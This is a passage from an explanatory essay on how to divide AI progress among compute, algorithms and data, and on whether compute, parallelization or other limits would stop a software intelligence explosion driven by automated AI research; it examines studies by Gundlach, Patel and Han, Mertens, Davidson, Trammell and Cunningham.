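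The balance in the second row is how to split extra compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team later found that this used too little text. By their formula, the same increase in compute should go on a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Getting the split wrong does more harm in very large models.

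These two changes together make up 88 per cent of the log gain from algorithms, not of AI progress as a whole. They wouldn't necessarily have produced 88 per cent of the benefit without more compute, because their gains are this large only at a large scale.

### The choice of an older method

Suppose a company trains a new Transformer every year with the same design but more compute each time. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so someone who measures progress against the LSTM will report that the company's algorithms are improving, even though they haven't changed.

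Gundlach and colleagues give figures for "mixture of experts" models, which send each word through only part of the network. If developers keep increasing their compute, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at about 2 times that of an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. A claim that algorithms improve by a certain percentage a year is therefore incomplete unless we know which older method they are being compared with.

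The increase in the advantage over the LSTM requires both the better design and the larger scale, because an LSTM with the extra compute would not have gained as much. Any rule that credits this additional benefit to compute or design alone is a convention.

### How far the result depends on extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had thousands of times more. Epoch AI's review calls extrapolating the results to large models heroic because it spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, small differences in the slopes lead to large differences in the extrapolated results.

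Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger. When they kept the curves matched to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain ranged from 485 times to 35,860 times. Without that match, it ranged from 17 times to 2.16 million times. The second test is too harsh, because it also changes the losses within the range of the experiments, but even the first test leaves the total very uncertain.

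The total also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 times instead of 3,360. The share due to the scale-dependent changes hardly moved, from close to 90 per cent to 88.

The comparison may also understate how well large LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have put much less work into large LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the Transformer's advantage. The experiments give good evidence that the advantage grew over the range they covered, but the figure of 352 times at the scale of 2023 is a projection.

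### How much of the progress is data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's review recounts his argument that developers used to train models on almost unsorted web pages, but now filter the text heavily and add synthetic data, which other models write to teach particular skills. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

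The review finds this plausible, partly because designs haven't changed enough to explain the measured gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and the two designs are broadly similar. Yet if efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is the review's guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient.

Better data can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger model, BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. But the 3 per cent figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so part of the apparent saving is compute that somebody else had already used.

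Some evidence counts against Millidge's view, or at least doesn't clearly support it. Studies that try to leave out models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still find very fast progress. Ho and colleagues attributed nearly all algorithmic progress to getting more from the same amount of text, which fits his view, but their method couldn't distinguish better text from better use of it, and small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result. The review concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but neither clearly accounts for the whole gain.

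A more direct test is to change the data and the algorithm separately, as the baker did with the yeast and the kitchen. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using seven public training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The improvement in data helped as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the improvement in recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

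Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is 12 divided by 3.7. Since these gains are multiples, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, which makes the gain from data 1.9 times as large. Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han's figure for changing both together, 1.57 times a year, gives only about a 15-fold gain over six years. So these gains overlap too. Data accounts for 52 to 92 per cent of the logarithm of the joint gain, depending on how much of the overlap we credit to data.

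They nevertheless call the gains mostly independent, because a model that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each collection explains 88 per cent of the variance in the test scores. That figure describes variation across the whole grid of combinations. As with the rectangles, it doesn't rule out an interaction, and the comparison between 2019 and 2025 involves only the corners of the grid.

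Patel and Han may both be right, and so may Gundlach and colleagues, who give most of the credit to a change of design, the Transformer. Patel and Han's baseline was GPT-2, so every recipe in their experiment was already a Transformer and the experiment did not measure the gain from that change. It is quite possible that the Transformer was the largest improvement after 2012 and that better data was the largest after 2019.

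The experiment also misses some benefits of better algorithms. Many improvements keep the training of very large models from failing, so they make more compute usable without saving any in a small model. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. The choice of test also affects which data look best. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the questions were about ordinary English text.

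### Why some models are better than others

Compute can also explain differences among models rather than progress over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with each model's compute, release period and developer. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, compute explained 32 per cent of the variance in scores, and another 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

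This analysis measures variation among models, so each percentage applies to the group of models studied. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45 per cent of the variation. Progress shared by all developers explained only 3 to 10 per cent, depending on the group of models, even though it was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period. It explained little because the models all came out within about two and a half years, while those near the top of the compute range had over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom.

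Mertens and colleagues also ask a difference question. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent. They measure this in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and divide the rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
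| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the companies | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for about 116 per cent of the rise. The share exceeds 100 per cent because one of the other contributions is negative. By this estimate, the extra compute alone would have raised the score to about 89 per cent, but GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than we would expect from OpenAI's other models.

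Mertens and colleagues got the opposite answer from the same regression when they looked at the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15 per cent. Between an early Google model and a later one from Nvidia, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose from 16.6 to 18.0 per cent. The change in compute can't explain the higher score, because shared progress and differences between the companies made up for the lost compute in roughly equal parts.

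The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, is less sound. It is based on compute's share of single scores, 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B's and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on how much compute we treat as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ calculations. Starting from 10²¹ instead would reduce compute's share of the same scores to about 62 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 83 per cent for GPT-4.5.

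The comparison between the two models avoids this problem, because the starting point cancels out. It still relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. Leaving out all models with such estimates didn't change the general pattern. The study also excludes reasoning models, which do extra calculation before they answer. When the ten in the data were included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale. So we can't use the result to explain what drove improvements after early 2025.

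### Wording that survives

Three of these studies report a figure of 88 per cent, each for a different quantity. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, two changes produce 88 per cent of an algorithmic gain. In Patel and Han's, the separate effects of data and recipe explain 88 per cent of the variance in a grid of scores. In Mertens and colleagues', 88 per cent is compute's supposed share of one model's score. Someone who cited the figure without saying what it measures could use it to support almost any position in the debate.

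Most of the claims can be repaired by stating what they compare:

| Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Image recognition improved 45 per cent because of compute, 45 because of algorithms and 10 because of data. | These are rough shares of the gain in ImageNet accuracy since AlexNet, if we average over the order of the changes. The shares differ between models. |
| Algorithms made AI 22,000 times more efficient. | Matching large models of 2023 with the methods of about 2012 might have taken thousands of times the compute. For small models, the gain was probably less than 100 times. |
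| Algorithmic progress is really data progress. | In small models, newer public data saved more compute than newer public recipes between 2019 and 2025. Nobody has shown this for the largest models. |
| Compute explains a third of AI performance. | Differences in compute explained 32 per cent of the variance in scores among 809 models. |
| Compute drove progress at the frontier. | The increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was enough, by one estimate, to produce the whole rise in their scores on a broad test. |

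The claim that 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's ability comes from compute can't be repaired this way, because it is about a single model, without a comparison to anything else.

Naming a single cause is justified only for some pairs of models. If a developer trains the same design on the same kind of text with ten times the compute, compute explains the improvement. In an example from Epoch AI's review, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, an earlier version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used. The amount of compute can't explain that gap, but both the algorithms and the data had changed, so the comparison doesn't justify naming either one alone.

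## Judge claims about what will limit AI progress next

Suppose a bus company had 10 buses and 10 drivers, and now has 20 of each. It can run twice as many buses, and any even-handed method attributes half of that growth to the buses and half to the drivers. Next year the company can hire 20 more drivers but can't buy any buses. There will be no growth, because there will be no buses for the new drivers. Someone who relied on the drivers' 50 per cent share might wrongly expect growth to continue at half the old rate.

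The same 50 per cent share can also precede rapid growth. When two factors with equal weights have always grown together, past data look the same whether the outcome is their sum, product or minimum. But if one factor then stops growing while the other increases a hundredfold, the outcome rises about 50-fold if it is a sum and not at all if it is a minimum.

So even if we knew that compute had accounted for half of past AI progress, we couldn't say what would happen if compute stopped growing or the supply of researchers surged. That supply could now realistically surge, because companies are giving AI systems more of the work of developing AI. According to *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, this trend points to a system that could design and develop its own successor, "given enough compute".

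The dispute is about that condition. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who may then find still better algorithms. If this made progress accelerate without extra chips, it would be a "software intelligence explosion". But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and progress might stall for lack of it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

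### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee quadruples when σ is 2, doubles when σ is 1 and stays the same when σ is 0.

They estimated σ in two ways. Measuring research compute in calculations gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes. Measuring it in frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs, gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

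The same purchases can support both results. Suppose a company's wages stay the same while the price of a calculation falls by 90%. Its largest models now need 100 times as much calculation, and it uses 100 times as much research compute per employee.

The price of a calculation fell to a tenth of what it was, and the company used 100 times as many, so σ is 2 when compute is measured in calculations. But a frontier experiment now needs 100 times as many calculations, so it became ten times more expensive. The company still runs as many experiments per employee as before and didn't replace any with people in response to the higher price, so σ is 0 when compute is measured in experiments.

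If AI labour becomes abundant while compute stays fixed, the first result implies that more labour can keep raising research effort. Progress could then accelerate, provided that the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second result implies that research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers could have set off explosive progress by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

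Neither estimate is secure. If calculations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the first estimate, but the estimate changed completely. It also falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling appears.

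The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The wrong fraction wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant. But assuming a constant fraction also implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the data can't show companies running more or fewer experiments as the price changed, only hiring more or fewer people. Whitfill and Wu accept that this version could be badly wrong if the true fraction varied.

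### The case for a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson sets out the argument for a compute bottleneck, and his reasons for doubting it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The argument is that AI researchers usually have to run experiments, which use compute, to find out what works. A million brilliant researchers could waste less compute by choosing and designing their experiments better, but eventually there would be no waste left to remove. Each new idea would also take more experiments to find than the last, so with fixed compute, progress would slow.

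Economists can make this more precise with the substitution formula, where the outcome is now the speed of progress in algorithms. These are the speeds it gives, compared with today's, if compute stays fixed and the two factors have equal weights:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
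| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

The first row roughly matches an estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could not make progress six times as fast as it is today.

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply the manufacturing figure. Such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so, but over longer periods firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of, and AI researchers thinking at high speed might reorganize their work in days.

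The estimates also cover only the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

These points weaken the evidence that the maximum speed is low, but they don't show that it is high. Davidson mostly relies on his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum below ten times today's speed is implausible. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

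He also argues that AI research may be a strong-link problem. Companies might improve their systems through small experiments, better tools built around existing models, or data that the models generate. If even one of these routes needs little compute, a shortage of compute won't stop progress.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that limited compute would therefore do little to slow an explosion early on but could slow it later. The table partly supports him. The last two rows hardly differ with ten times the labour, but they already differ threefold with 1,000 times the labour. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

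### What the formula implies about the past

A formula used to predict AI progress should also fit past progress. Someone in 2012 could have started from that year's balance of people and compute, used a σ of 0.71, and concluded that no amount of extra compute would make AI research six times faster.

Suppose that compute for experiments has since grown roughly 100-million-fold and the number of researchers roughly a thousandfold. By the same formula, compute would now be so plentiful relative to researchers that doubling it would speed up research by less than 1 per cent. Companies would have almost no reason to buy more chips for research, yet they are spending heavily on them.

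If we instead assume that people and compute are in balance today, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1 per cent, which is also hard to believe. When two factors have grown at such different rates, a low σ implies that adding more of one of them would barely speed up progress at the start or end of the period.

Defenders of the bottleneck can avoid this result by counting frontier experiments instead of calculations. Training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of frontier experiments that companies can afford hasn't risen by a factor of millions. The disagreement is therefore about which unit to use, as it was with Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

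Davidson replies that researchers may not need frontier experiments, because they can learn from much smaller ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can also run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. He adds that the number of frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than total compute. If frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

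That last argument would be stronger if we could measure progress in algorithms separately from compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, so the growth of training runs may have raised the measured rate of progress and hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

### Limits on dividing the work

A million AI researchers could be held back by more than compute. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that the limit may be how far they can divide the work among themselves. Adding teams doesn't always add discoveries the way adding factories adds shoes, because two teams may make the same discovery. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

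Economists' usual models allow for some duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress. But the models set no upper limit on that rate, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

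AI research has similar delays. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, 100 experiments take nearly two years, whether a company has 1,000 AI researchers or a billion. Extra compute lets the company run more series in parallel, but doesn't shorten any one series. The company also couldn't skip the series by trying every possible model at once, because a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

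The researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work. AI systems have some advantages here, since a new copy can start with everything the others know and doesn't need years of training. But the copies tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities. One is the supply of researchers and compute, and the other is "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let them work side by side. If those tools improve at least as fast as the supply grows, they don't slow an explosion. If they improve more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may raise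 the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

We can't tell from past growth which of these will happen. Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them, and when the scarcer factor alone sets output, the more plentiful one has no visible effect. Similarly, a bus company that has always been short of drivers doesn't know from experience how many it could employ before running out of buses.

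Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measure how much each group achieved in a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents began to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one leaves out a factor that hardly anyone has measured.

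### Multiply the effects around a loop

All these possible limits affect the same loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating.

The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.4 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.4, or 0.8.

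Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, because they provide tools for further work but use up the easiest ideas. If 1 per cent better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.3 per cent in this way, the total is 1.1. The condition for what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration is that this total exceeds 1:

direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capability × capability's effect on discovery) > 1

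If the loop's combined elasticity is 1.1, making algorithms 1 per cent better makes discoveries come 1.1 per cent faster, so the percentage growth rate rises. If it is 0.9, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and the acceleration dies out unless people add more researchers or compute. Either step's elasticity can also shrink over time. Because the combined elasticity is the product of the two, better algorithms stop speeding up discoveries if either one falls to zero.

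AI might also speed up only part of the work. The rest of the work then limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law, so the acceleration is temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first number is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

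The third number is the effect of algorithms on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as adding the compute those algorithms save. On past evidence, multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, so the third number is 6.5.

The second number, *e*, is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more point of capability. Nobody has measured it, so they work out how large it would have to be:

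1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* > 0.15

A one-point gain, roughly the difference in score between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

For comparison, they use Anthropic's reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers who used a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

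Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' labour is also only one part of research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't do the same for research as a whole. For both reasons, the true average is probably below 9 per cent.

But we can't infer the benefit of the latest point from an average over 16 points. If all the benefit had come from the last four points, each of those four would have raised productivity by 41 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of an extra point to be rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

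The 15 per cent is uncertain too. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites an estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure from three to ten raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the required gain to about 7 per cent, which is less than 9. But if research effort has grown faster than assumed, the return is lower and the required gain is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Comparing 9 with 15 per cent therefore can't settle whether an acceleration has begun.

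### More AI researchers or better ones

Another estimate comes closer to an even chance. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Tadepalli assumes that extra copies of a weak system can't make up for tasks it can't do, just as a large number of first-year students can't do the work of one outstanding researcher.

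An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour could raise output to at most about six times what the human researchers could produce alone if half of the tasks were automated, and about 370 times if 90 per cent were. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

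Tadepalli measures each improvement by its return, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for each extends well below 1. He ran simulations with values drawn from these ranges, and 49 per cent ended in an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

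He also calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else would remove 24 per cent. Only learning both would remove the other 31 per cent, much as an interaction in the analysis of variance belongs to neither factor alone. These percentages describe variation across his simulations, so they don't mean that efficiency would cause 45 per cent of an explosion.

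Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that companies use to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models, which is what most people who expect a bottleneck are worried about. So the 49 per cent also doesn't imply an even chance of an explosion in the real world.

### When better algorithms stop helping

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how training compute could become the limit. Researchers often assume that capability depends on the product of algorithms and compute, A × T, so that improving algorithms always helps. The appendix compares this with an extreme alternative in which an algorithm is useful only if there is enough compute to take advantage of it:

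capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithms and compute both double every year until year 3, when compute stops growing:

| Year | Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 64 |

The two formulas give identical results for the first three years, so someone who had only that record could not choose between them and would give algorithms the same share of the progress under either. After that, better algorithms keep raising capability under the first formula, but under the second they make no difference until the company has more compute.

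Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that some algorithms help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues say this evidence conclusively rules out the simple product, so they use the second formula. That conclusion is too strong for today's largest models, because the experiments have to be extrapolated so far to reach them. Epoch AI also regards algorithms of this kind as a compute bottleneck for a software intelligence explosion. But it notes that some earlier forecasts underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting that makes an explosion more likely.

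Another possible explanation for the evidence is that developers found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year and looked for ways to use it. If their compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make small training runs more effective, as university researchers with little compute already do. In that case, the limit in the table might apply only to the kind of algorithm that companies have developed so far.

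Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed for long if AI is profitable, because companies can spend the revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this reinvestment in a larger version of their model, where it adds feedback loops that can sustain acceleration even if better algorithms can't do so alone. Those loops would be slower, and they depend on companies being able to build data centres. The paper cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

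### What laboratories could measure

In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for a bottleneck in data, experiments or compute, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much faster algorithms improve as AI systems become more capable.

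AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three things above all:

- how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the companies, which requires the training compute of models released since 2024
- how the companies divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems
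- how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances that it produces

The spending figures would help because a company that spends well will spend more on factors that add more to its research. There is currently no public figure for how much companies spend on running AI systems for research.

To learn how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which spending alone won't show, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. This is the gardener's test of water and fertilizer, except that the managers guess the results. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest labour and compute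 can't easily replace each other.

The answers would be most reliable for changes of about that size. A manager who has worked with 100 researchers may have a good idea of what 200 could do with the same chips, but has no experience that would help predict what a million could do.
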